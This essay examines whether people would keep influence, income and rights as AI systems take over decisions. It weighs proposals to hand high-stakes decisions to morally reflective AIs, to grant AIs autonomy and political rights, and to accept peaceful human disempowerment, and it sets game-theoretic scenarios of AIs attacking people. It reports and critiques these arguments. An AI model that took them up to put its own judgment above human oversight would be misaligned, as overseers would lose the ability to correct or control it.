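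But few AI systems are free of human control. The supplier's engineer decides how heavily the budget system weighs roads against libraries, so the residents do have somebody above them. They could end this inequality by gaining as much influence over the weights as the engineer has, or by ensuring that nobody could change the weights. Pettit would accept only a version of the first remedy, because the second would leave everyone under a power they could not control.

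Pettit also objects that, on Kolodny's account, a powerful person can end someone's inferiority just by adopting a better attitude. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald were kind and regretted having this power, Kolodny's complaint would disappear, although Nora would still need the law to change. Similarly, if the engineer promised never to touch the weights again, the residents might stop feeling inferior, but they would still depend on the promise.

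It is hard to see why only humans could be superiors. Kolodny traces people's dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders that rank group members among other social animals. If AI citizens lived in the town, expected residents to defer to them and got the best seats at public meetings, residents would probably feel inferior to them much as they would to human superiors.

Even an AI that nobody resented might leave people without something they value. Sparks and Jayaram point out that a convicted person can blame a harsh judge, who may be affected by the blame, whereas nobody can sensibly blame a program. Ordinary people can judge the officials who judge them, and this gives them some influence over how officials treat them. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure whether a democratic community needs relationships in which each side can judge the other, or whether being able to criticise a system is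 enough.

### Judging rulers by results

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks nobody has a basic right to a share of political power. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argued that democracy is a tool that people should keep only if it produces better results over time than any feasible alternative. Voting gives people power over one another. When Marta votes to spend less on schools, she helps decide what happens to other people's children, and Arneson thinks she needs a better justification for this power than her wish to have it.

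The argument is much stronger for the budget than for Marta's hip treatment, because choosing physiotherapy gives her no power over anyone else. It also has the awkward consequence that an instrumentalist would have to prefer a budget system to the elected council if the system produced better results and would continue to do so.

David Estlund calls rule by the wise "epistocracy". In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that knowing more does not entitle someone to rule, since others can always answer, "You might be right, but what makes you boss?" A man may know far more than his neighbour about nutrition, but he can't order her to eat vegetables. An instrumentalist can reply that a majority of voters would find the question just as hard to answer. Somebody has to set a town's budget, and the residents who lose the vote must live with it too. Estlund answers that all reasonable people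 could accept democracy as a procedure, but they will always disagree about who is wise.

### The case for handing over

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, goes further than Arneson. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. Engineers could train AIs to be virtuous, whereas evolution did not select people for virtue. Decisions about dangerous technologies may also become too complicated for people, or have to be made faster than a person can read a report.

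The essay's main argument is that AIs that reflected carefully on ethics might notice and correct society's moral mistakes. Nearly every past society has accepted something terrible, such as slavery or torture, so it would be surprising if the present one were the first that didn't. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people may be making such a mistake about wild animals, which suffer in enormous numbers without most people ever thinking about it.

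Bentham's Bulldog argues that taking advice from AIs would not be enough, because people can be expected to ignore the advice they most need. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, for example, go on eating it. The blogger also guesses that a future guided by the best compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future without such guidance would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best. These figures are only guesses, but the argument doesn't need them to be so extreme, as long as AIs would make better decisions than people with good advice, by enough to justify taking control away from those people.

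Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over to today's systems. An AI would first have to meet six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that it has no hidden aims, either from how it behaves when it could misbehave or from research into its inner workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: it cares about moral truth and sometimes reaches conclusions that people don't hold. Professional philosophers could judge whether it reasons better than the best of them.
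- No lock-in: it remains willing to revise its values.
- Coherence: its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: it is capable enough for the decisions it would take over, and vastly more capable than people before it takes over most of them.
- Testing: it has done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and people have spent some time making important decisions with its advice.

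These conditions all concern the AI, and none requires the consent of the people it would govern. Some are also hard to check. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI models already give more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people do, but good answers are weak evidence of how a system would use power. The essay suggests requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before governments hand over power, to prevent a company or government from building an AI that served its own interests. This would offer less protection if the companies had trained their AIs in similar ways, since the AIs might share mistakes.

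### Elections and chess

Bentham's Bulldog compares handing control to AIs with electing representatives, who also decide things for other people. But voters can remove their representatives. The essay partly accepts this point and says an early handoff should ideally be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. If that process worked, people would be delegating, and Pettit's objection would be much weaker.

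A working power to take back control from the AIs would undermine the essay's reason for handing it over. Suppose the AIs decided to spend a fifth of the world's income on reducing the suffering of wild animals. People who would have ignored this as advice would probably take back control once it became policy. If they couldn't, they would be living under the sort of power that Sparrow describes. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that people often keep a policy once they see that it works, even if they would never have voted for it. This does happen, but it is least likely with the unpopular decisions that Bentham's Bulldog most wants AIs to make.

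Bentham's Bulldog also thinks a human veto would make a superintelligence's decisions worse, just as an amateur's veto would make Magnus Carlsen play worse chess. But Carlsen and the amateur both want to win, and the rules define winning. The residents disagree about whether the town should spend its money on roads or a library, so they disagree about what the budget system should try to achieve.

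The essay answers that if there are moral truths, a reflective AI is more likely than people to find them. If there are none, the AI could work out what people would believe after careful reflection and give each view influence in proportion to how many would hold it, like seats in a parliament. But the residents would have trouble checking its work. Suppose the system announced that 60% of them would prefer roads if they thought about it long enough. They could test this only by doing the thinking themselves, and the system might say they hadn't done enough.

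### Voters who don't exist yet

Bentham's Bulldog expects most future beings to be digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. If humans kept all political power, they would shut these minds out of decisions about the minds' own lives, much as past societies shut out women and slaves. The blogger's most promising proposal is therefore to give AIs political rights. Humans would then gradually lose control because they would be a small minority of citizens.

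The argument also relies on very large numbers. The essay cites a rough estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. Even if giving up one human vote had only a one-in-a-million chance of helping each of a quadrillion digital minds, it would help a billion of them on average. But the same calculation would justify taking Marta's house, or her life, if that helped them too. Anyone who thinks she has rights against this has to explain why her share of political power is different. An instrumentalist can answer that her vote, unlike her house, gives her power over others.

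If digital minds are conscious and can understand politics, it is hard to justify denying them a vote. This supports sharing power with them but not giving it to the wisest AIs. A billion ordinary digital minds ruled by a superintelligence would have no more say than Marta. Votes for digital minds would also need new rules, because software is easy to copy. A company that made 10,001 copies of one AI citizen could outvote all 10,000 adults in the town.

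Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise that would let people control the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about what happens near Earth than about distant galaxies, so both sides could get most of what they want. Marta could keep authority over her treatment, and the residents could write their own budget. This makes handoff much more attractive, because its largest expected gains would come from places where people lose the least by giving up control.

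Bentham's Bulldog recognises that the compromise has costs, since people could go on making moral mistakes near Earth. The compromise would also leave people dependent on AIs that controlled almost everything else. If the AIs could take the solar system at any time, people would be free there only with the AIs' permission.

### Peaceful disempowerment

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes two ways people could lose power. In violent disempowerment, AIs kill people, steal their wealth or take away their legal rights. In peaceful disempowerment, people keep their lives, property and rights but gradually come to hold a much smaller share of the world's wealth, prestige and decision-making authority. Barnett thinks peaceful disempowerment could be morally acceptable, and compares people to an aristocracy whose members did well even as their class lost power.

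His main reason is that a mind's rights should not depend on what it is made of. People let children grow up, gain the freedoms of adults and become powerful, and he sees no reason in principle to treat sufficiently sophisticated AIs differently. To show what is wrong with building AIs to serve, he imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve, and who would rewrite its mind if it developed a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips. Bales also argues, in *Against Willing Servitude*, that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Sparrow thought an AI incapable of wanting to act against people's interests would leave them free, but these arguments suggest that designing it that way might wrong the AI.

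A month later, in *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Barnett argued that protecting capable AIs from harm would not be enough. He thinks they would resemble human adults, who need the freedom to choose their work, own property and make contracts. He warned that without legal rights, AIs' well-being would "depend entirely on external enforcement rather than their own agency".

Barnett thinks it is bad for AIs if their well-being depends on another group to enforce the law. This is in tension with his acceptance of human disempowerment. If AIs held nearly all political power, people's well-being would depend on AIs in the same way, so he needs to explain why that would be acceptable for people.

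He has a reasonable answer. The freedoms he wants for AIs are mainly personal and economic, and people would keep theirs. They would lose only their share of collective power, and he doesn't claim that anyone should have a particular amount of it. Suppose 90,000 AI citizens joined the town's 10,000 adults and everyone had one vote. Marta's share of the vote would fall from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, but she never had much chance of deciding an election. The same would happen if 90,000 humans moved in, and few people would say that the newcomers had wronged her by voting.

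Republican political theorists disagree about how much it matters if people lose their collective power. *Response to Frank Lovett's Review of Liberal Freedom* associates freedom with self-government, including a say in the social conditions under which people act. On that view, people who lost this power would be less free even if nobody interfered in their private lives. Frank Lovett regards self-government as secondary, so he can ask whether excluding people from politics might sometimes be compatible with reducing domination.

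Barnett's answer works best if AI citizens vote in different ways, as human newcomers would. Marta could then find allies among them and sometimes be on the winning side. If all 90,000 voted the same way, the original residents would each have an equal vote but no collective jurisdiction, because the AIs could outvote them on any issue, even if the residents were unanimous.

People also can't keep their personal liberty entirely separate from collective power. As Pettit points out, basic liberties need laws to define them, and courts to keep interpreting those laws as circumstances change. Marta's right to refuse an operation depends on which refusals are legally valid. The AI majority might decide, for good medical reasons, that a refusal is valid only if the patient scores 80% on a test about the risks. Marta would still have a legal right to refuse, but she could use it only if she passed.

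## Would rights and income last without influence?

If AI citizens outvoted the town's residents on everything, they could change the law to take away Marta's income and her right to sue. Barnett's case for peaceful disempowerment assumes that people who lost their share of power would keep their property and rights. Whether they would depends on how governments, courts and companies treat people whose help they no longer need, and history offers some evidence on this.

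### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's labour, taxes, military service and consent.
2. AI can replace people in most of these roles.
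3. Once institutions need people less, the means by which people deliberately steer them, such as voting and choosing what to buy, become weaker too.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture make one another worse.

They conclude that institutions would drift away from what people want, perhaps until people could no longer meet their basic needs.

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. Similarly, a government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order. In August 1991, commanders of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail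 Gorbachev collapsed. An army of drones might have no one who could refuse such an order. The spread of harmful beliefs has had a similar limit, since a belief that ruined the communities holding it usually disappeared with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

The fourth premise is meant to answer the objection that the state could step in if wages collapsed. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, every household would depend on it for income, while it would no longer depend on households for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem from the economy to the state without solving it.

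All four premises are empirical. The first is a claim about history that researchers can test now. The second is a forecast about technology. The third and fourth are predictions about what would follow, so the best available tests are cases where a state had unusually little need for its people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, energy or land because AI systems outbid them. Marta's town is already close to relative disempowerment, and its residents need to know whether that leads to absolute disempowerment.

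### Votes that prevented revolutions

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that rich elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. They argued that elites gave votes rather than money because poorer people would not have believed a promise of money.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a successful revolution would be worth €4,000 a year to each poor household. The rich can afford to pay each household €10,000 in any one year, but have a reason to pay only in years when a revolt could succeed. If those years come every other year, households can expect an average of €5,000 a year and do better not to revolt. If they come once in ten years, households can expect only €1,000 a year, so they do better to revolt when they can. The rich could promise €4,000 every year, but they would stop paying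 once the danger had passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because poor households can then set the taxes themselves.

Acemoglu and Robinson also apply the model to Germany, where they thought a well-organised socialist movement posed a lasting threat. Bismarck introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s without giving up much power. If a revolt could never succeed, the rich in the model would pay nothing and have no reason to share power.

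There is good evidence that fear of unrest mattered in Britain. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that in the 1831 election, constituencies closer to the previous winter's riots by farmworkers were more likely to elect supporters of a wider franchise. But Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) offered another explanation for later reforms. They argued that politicians could win over a small electorate with favours, but had to offer a large one things everyone could use, such as clean water. Much of the elite wanted clean water too, so it had a reason to widen the vote even without a threat of unrest.

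Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies the first explanation to AI. He argues that advanced economies built welfare states to hold off socialist revolution, and that owners of capital have always needed workers. If AI and robots ended that need, elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income and some incentive to undo reforms such as public education. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

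States have sometimes helped people they did not need. Britain spent about sixty years suppressing the Atlantic slave trade, and the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that the campaign cost it nearly 2% of national income a year. Enslaved Africans had no votes in Britain and little means of threatening it, but they had allies there who could vote and petition Parliament. Moral conviction can therefore lead a state to help people it does not need, but only if enough of the people with power hold that conviction. Residents without influence would have to hope that whoever controlled the town's systems felt obliged to help them.

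### Were institutions serving people before AI?

Another critic argued in 2026 that Kulveit and colleagues are too optimistic in describing existing institutions as fairly well aligned with what people want. In the critic's view, even before people delegated much to AI, American schools, news media and government had begun to serve narrower purposes, and people had become less able to notice and correct this. For example, the share of American adults with the weakest reading skills rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

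The critic's best evidence about government comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), who compared survey answers with what the American government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. Once they allowed for the preferences of affluent people and organised interests, the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on policy. Other researchers pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of these questions, and that where they disagreed, the rich got their way about 53% of the time.

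If Gilens and Page are right, average Americans have had little say for decades and have still kept their legal rights and most of their income. That might mean people don't need much influence to be safe. It might also mean they were protected because employers needed workers and the government needed taxpayers. The first premise predicts the second explanation. If that explanation is correct, the town would be in more danger once employers and the government no longer needed its people.

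### Oil wealth and democracy

A government with oil revenue may not need its citizens' taxes, and AI might have a similar effect. Kulveit and colleagues therefore cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, as an existing example of their theory.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some support for three explanations. The first is that governments with oil money could keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduced public demand for a say in government. The second is that they could pay for stronger security forces. The third is that their people were less likely to move into the kinds of skilled work that seem to help people organise and press for democracy.

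Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with older differences between countries. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been an autocracy without oil. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on natural resources. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests resources seemed to help democracy.

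Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil could not have freed governments in developing countries from their citizens before the 1970s, because foreign companies kept much of the profit until then. After governments took control of the industry, oil did seem to make autocracies less likely to become democratic. This is a reasonable defence, although it leaves a shorter period to study. The evidence is stronger that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it destroys established democracies. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it is still a democracy.

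The Gulf monarchies most closely resemble Marta's town. Qatari citizens pay no income tax and get free healthcare, schooling and often a government job. They first voted for members of the country's legislative council in 2021, and in a 2024 referendum they approved a return to having the emir appoint all of its members. Generous provision has lasted for half a century even though citizens have had very little say in government, which counts against the more pessimistic versions of the theory.

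Qatar's foreign residents also fit the first premise poorly. They make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet they have far fewer rights and benefits than citizens, whose labour the economy could more easily do without. Being needed doesn't seem to protect people much if an employer can easily replace them. Citizens have other advantages, such as family and tribal ties to the rulers and the ability to cause trouble inside the country.

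Rulers seem to take that ability seriously. As revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia banned protests and announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. But in 2020, when the danger was lower and money was short, it tripled its sales tax to 15% and ended a monthly cost-of-living allowance for public employees. If AI surveillance could stop a revolt before it started, the reason for the 2011 spending would disappear.

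People can lose their legal standing too, as happened in Kuwait. The emir suspended the elected parliament in May 2024, and the government then began withdrawing citizenship on a large scale. By May 2025, AFP had counted more than 37,000 people who had lost it, including at least 26,000 women, many of whom had become Kuwaiti by marriage. The government said these women would keep their social benefits, but they lost their political rights, and Kuwaiti courts generally have no authority to review decisions about nationality. The women now depend mainly on the government's promise to continue their benefits.

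### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. A state fund invests part of the oil revenue, and a formula in state law ties the dividend to the fund's earnings over five years. Residents came to regard the dividend as theirs. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and 83% said no.

Oil prices fell sharply after 2014 and left the state with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula entitled residents to the full amount.

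The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal, but it also forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance, with few exceptions. The court held that the dividend was not an exception. The legislature therefore has to approve the money every year, and the governor can veto it. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, but the old formula, still in state law, would have paid around $3,800.

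Alaskans had no immunity in Hohfeld's sense, because the legislature could change what they were owed. The formula was therefore a starting point for an annual negotiation rather than the lasting claim it looked like. Marta's income may be no safer, even if the town's law requires the council to pay it.

Alaskans still had political influence, though. The officials who cut the dividend had to face voters, and a smaller dividend left more money for schools and other services that voters also wanted. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised larger payments, but the legislature never gave him all he asked for. The case shows that an income that looks secure depends on politics. It doesn't show what would happen to that income if residents had no part in politics and so couldn't bargain over the amount each year.

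Putting the dividend in the constitution would make it harder to cut. But stopping a cut would still require somebody to bring a case, judges to rule against the government, and officials to obey the ruling.

### Dukes and samurai

Barnett compares people who lose power to AIs with an aristocracy whose members stayed well off. The history of British landowners partly supports the comparison. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block taxes, and by then farm rents had been falling for decades. Some families remain very rich. Others sold their land and houses, partly because Parliament raised the top rate of tax on inherited estates from 8% in 1894 to 80% by 1949. Russian landowners did much worse, because the Bolsheviks took their estates without compensation in 1917.

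British aristocrats kept so much partly because those who replaced them also owned property. A factory owner who wanted secure title to his factory had little reason to want courts that let the government seize a duke's fields. Some people expect AIs that owned things to respect human property because they too would want reliable property law. This assumes that the AIs could not easily write a law that protected only their own property. Governments have often limited property protection by race, religion or nationality.

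Japan's samurai resembled the town's residents more closely, because many of them lived on hereditary stipends that the state paid in return for military service. As Carvalho notes, their skill with swords was no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The new Meiji government introduced conscription in 1873, when samurai stipends took up about a third of its spending. In 1876 it forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for government bonds.

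Former lords got large bonds and mostly stayed rich. The interest on a lower samurai's bonds was often too small to live on, and inflation soon reduced its value. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them. The government ended the samurai's guaranteed income only a few years after it stopped needing them. They could still work, and some became teachers, policemen or businessmen, but a resident of the town whose income stopped might not find anyone willing to hire her.

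### Living on shares and taxes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the economic part of the theory. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. People could also tax AI income at more than 50% and share out the proceeds.

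Suppose the town's residents own a fund worth €500,000 for each adult. The fund earns 10% a year, and the economy also grows by 10% a year. If the residents spend 4% of the fund each year and reinvest the other 6%, each adult has €20,000 to spend in the first year. After 25 years the fund has grown more than fourfold, and each adult has about €86,000 a year to spend. But the economy has grown almost elevenfold, so the residents' share of it has fallen by about 60%.

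That would be relative disempowerment, and many residents would be delighted with it. The trouble would come from things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rose in line with the economy, €86,000 would buy only as much land as €8,000 had 25 years earlier. Residents could have excellent medicine and endless entertainment but be unable to afford somewhere to live. They could avoid this by owning land or spending less, so the result depends on which assets they hold as well as how much those assets are worth.

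Most people also have little capital. The essay accepts that its argument points towards economic power becoming highly concentrated. For ownership to be broad, somebody would have to distribute the shares and then stop people from losing them to fraud or bad luck.

Kulveit replied to the essay that investing in the whole economy would be difficult while AI was transforming it, because the most valuable companies might be new or closed to ordinary investors. More importantly, he argued that share ownership and taxation both rely on the state to enforce them. The essay's defenders pointed out that this is already true today. But a worker who loses her savings today can earn more, whereas people with no wages may go hungry if they lose their income, as a pensioner may if she loses her pension.

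Taxing AI also works only if the government can collect from companies far richer than itself. An AI business could claim whatever it bought for its own purposes as a business expense, as some human businesses do now. Even if the government collected the money, it would still have to choose to give it to people.

### AIs that look after their owners

Marta's agent might defend her better than she could defend herself. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that if AIs are truthful and do what their owners want, people will be warned before they lose influence and will have expert help in preventing it. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would have the motive and the means to stay in control. The essay's guess is therefore that power ending up with a few people, or badly aligned AIs causing a catastrophe, is about ten times more likely than well-aligned AIs leaving everyone without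 power.

It may not matter much to Marta whether she loses power to AIs or to fifty people. The essay agrees that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose labour was worthless. It objects mainly to the claim that the people at the top would lose out too. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem on whether ordinary people's rights and income would last.

Kulveit asked whom a government's AIs would obey. If they served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed, as the town's councillors do. If they served the president personally, a republic would have become a dictatorship. He compared officials with the British king to illustrate how formal power can outlast real power for centuries. The tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he can't spend it as he likes.

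English kings did not lose their power quietly, which weakens the comparison. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and in 1688 its leaders helped drive out James II. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. So the monarchy is better evidence that formal power can become empty than that this happens unnoticed.

Kulveit also disagrees with the essay about culture. The essay predicts that people with money will decide what kind of culture succeeds, because they will be the ones buying it. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what buyers want. He pointed out that anonymous social media accounts run by people with hardly any money can influence a billionaire's opinions. If AI-made films and companions persuaded residents that clinging to power was selfish, the residents might vote to give it up, and loyal agents would help them.

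Even a loyal agent can only help people use power they already have. Suppose Marta's agent discovers that the council plans to halve her income. It can explain the plan to her, file a claim and contact every other resident's agent. This could well work if the court's ruling binds the council. But if the council controls the police and can ignore the court, Marta will know what is happening to her without being able to stop it.

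The essay adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better knowledge and more capable AI. This is a sensible reason not to settle every detail now, but a society can lose its ability to respond in the meantime, as the town did when it let its finance staff go.

### Trading with AIs

A different proposal aims to prevent violence by giving AIs whose goals conflict with people's a reason to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that governments should let highly capable AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who injure them. They illustrate the danger of violence with invented scores.

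| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. A treaty not to attack would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the breach.

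Ordinary contracts are different because they are small enough for a court to enforce. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time, with each side gaining 3 points. After 1,667 such trades, each side would have gained more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking. Peace is then stable as long as each side expects the other to keep trading.

Salib and Goldstein don't consider that trading might end early, and they think discounting future gains would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is too optimistic. If each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, each side could expect about 1,000 trades and 3,000 points, however patient it was, so attacking would again look better. Larger gains from each trade would solve this, so the outcome depends heavily on what people have to sell.

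People could still find paid work even if AIs were better at every job. Salib and Goldstein imagine Alice, a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays Betty $300 to do it, though Betty takes twice as long, because the half hour would cost Alice $500 in lost fees. AIs with more valuable things to do might hire people for the same reason. But what Betty can charge depends on how scarce Alice's time is. If a million copies of Alice brought her fee down to $10 an hour, doing her own return would cost her $5, so Betty could charge at most $5.

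Salib and Goldstein accept that trade might fail to protect people. If AIs were short of computer chips, they could pay people to look after the machines. If they were short of energy, which people also need to live, they would do better to take it and let people die. They would also have no reason to trade if they became powerful enough to win a conflict with almost no losses. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose forbidding AIs to buy weapons or improve their own abilities without human oversight.

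All of this depends on courts that both sides obey and a government that can punish a very capable AI. Salib and Goldstein think private rights can be secure without political ones. They point out that foreign companies can't vote in the United States but can rely on its courts. Few governments tax foreign companies into ruin, because that would drive away valuable business. The same incentive would protect people in a society that AIs controlled, but only those the AIs wanted to do business with. Marta has no job and lives on a guaranteed income. If her flat is the only thing she has that an AI would pay for, the AIs would lose this incentive to protect her once she sold it.

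## What does the law require of the human decision-maker?

No court has yet had to protect people from a majority of AI citizens, but software already turns people down for loans, jobs and benefits, and many countries have laws about it. Such laws can give a person up to four things:

- notice that software took part in the decision;
- an explanation of how it reached the result;
- review by a human being;
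- a different decision.

Getting one of these doesn't guarantee the next. Suppose the town is in an EU country, and the benefits system rejects Marta's application for €200 a month towards help at home while her hip is bad. She could receive a prompt notice, a clear explanation and a careful review, and still not get the money.

### The ban on purely automated decisions

Marta's main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Refusing her a benefit does. An organisation may automate such a decision in only three situations:

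- automating it is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests;
- the person has explicitly consented.

The council has no contract with Marta. Consent would be a poor basis because it must be freely given, and she can hardly give it freely if refusing means going without the benefit. The council therefore needs a national law that authorises it to automate these claims. Because the system uses data about her health, that law must also serve a substantial public interest.

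The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, even though the article is worded like a right that Marta would have to claim. If no law authorises the council's system, its refusal is unlawful even if Marta has never heard of Article 22. In practice, somebody usually has to complain to a regulator or go to court before the council has to act.

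In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments seem to have been wary too. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and clarifies only the exception for contracts. A bank could rely on that exception even if an employee could have made the decision instead.

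The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament agrees its own position. Until the Council and Parliament adopt a new text, the existing Article 22 applies.

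### When a score is already a decision

The council's obvious way around the word "solely" is to have an officer sign every refusal. The leading judgment on this is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, decided whether to grant loans.

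The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ, the loan applicant, could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the credit agency would not have owed her one and the bank would not have known how the agency calculated the score.

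This reasoning could help Marta if a benefits officer signed her refusal. If the system recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 claims and the officer pays five of those 300 anyway, the officer has followed more than 98% of its refusals, which looks like "almost all cases". Marta's case differs in that the council runs both the system and the office, whereas SCHUFA was a separate company. But Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has applied the same reasoning to software the public employment service used to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, even though advisers had the last word.

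The CJEU did not set a percentage, and a low override rate does not prove that officers defer. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores, so the council could argue that its officers work differently. To rebut this, Marta's lawyer would need evidence of how the officers work, such as how long they spend on each file and which documents they open.

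### What makes human involvement meaningful?

EU data protection regulators, in guidelines revised in 2018, call for human oversight that is more than a token gesture. The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, though the CJEU has drawn on them.

These requirements resemble causal power and epistemic access, two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. The guidelines set no minimum time per case, but an officer with one minute per file could hardly consider all the data in it.

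The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. Under the new articles, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person.

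The Act also lets organisations automate far more decisions. They generally no longer need to fit one of the three exceptions, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, including health data, so they would still cover Marta's claim if it were made in a British town. A minister can specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, so the government could narrow or widen the protection without another Act.

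Under Britain's earlier law, the British regulator advised that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation, take other factors into account, and be able to reject it. California's privacy regulator has adopted similar requirements for businesses. A reviewer there must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

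California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that forbids employers from firing workers based on a decision made by AI alone. Like Article 22, the law raises the question of how much a manager has to do before the decision is no longer the AI's alone.

A reviewer could meet all these definitions and still defer to wrong advice, as physicians in the Pakistani trial did. A court can check an officer's powers and training fairly easily from documents, but would find it much harder to establish whether she formed her own view of Marta's claim.

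### What the council has to explain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The agency told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

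An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, decided that the agency had complied, although it had told CK nothing more. The CJEU did not rule on what she was entitled to know until February 2025, and the Viennese court still had to apply its answer.

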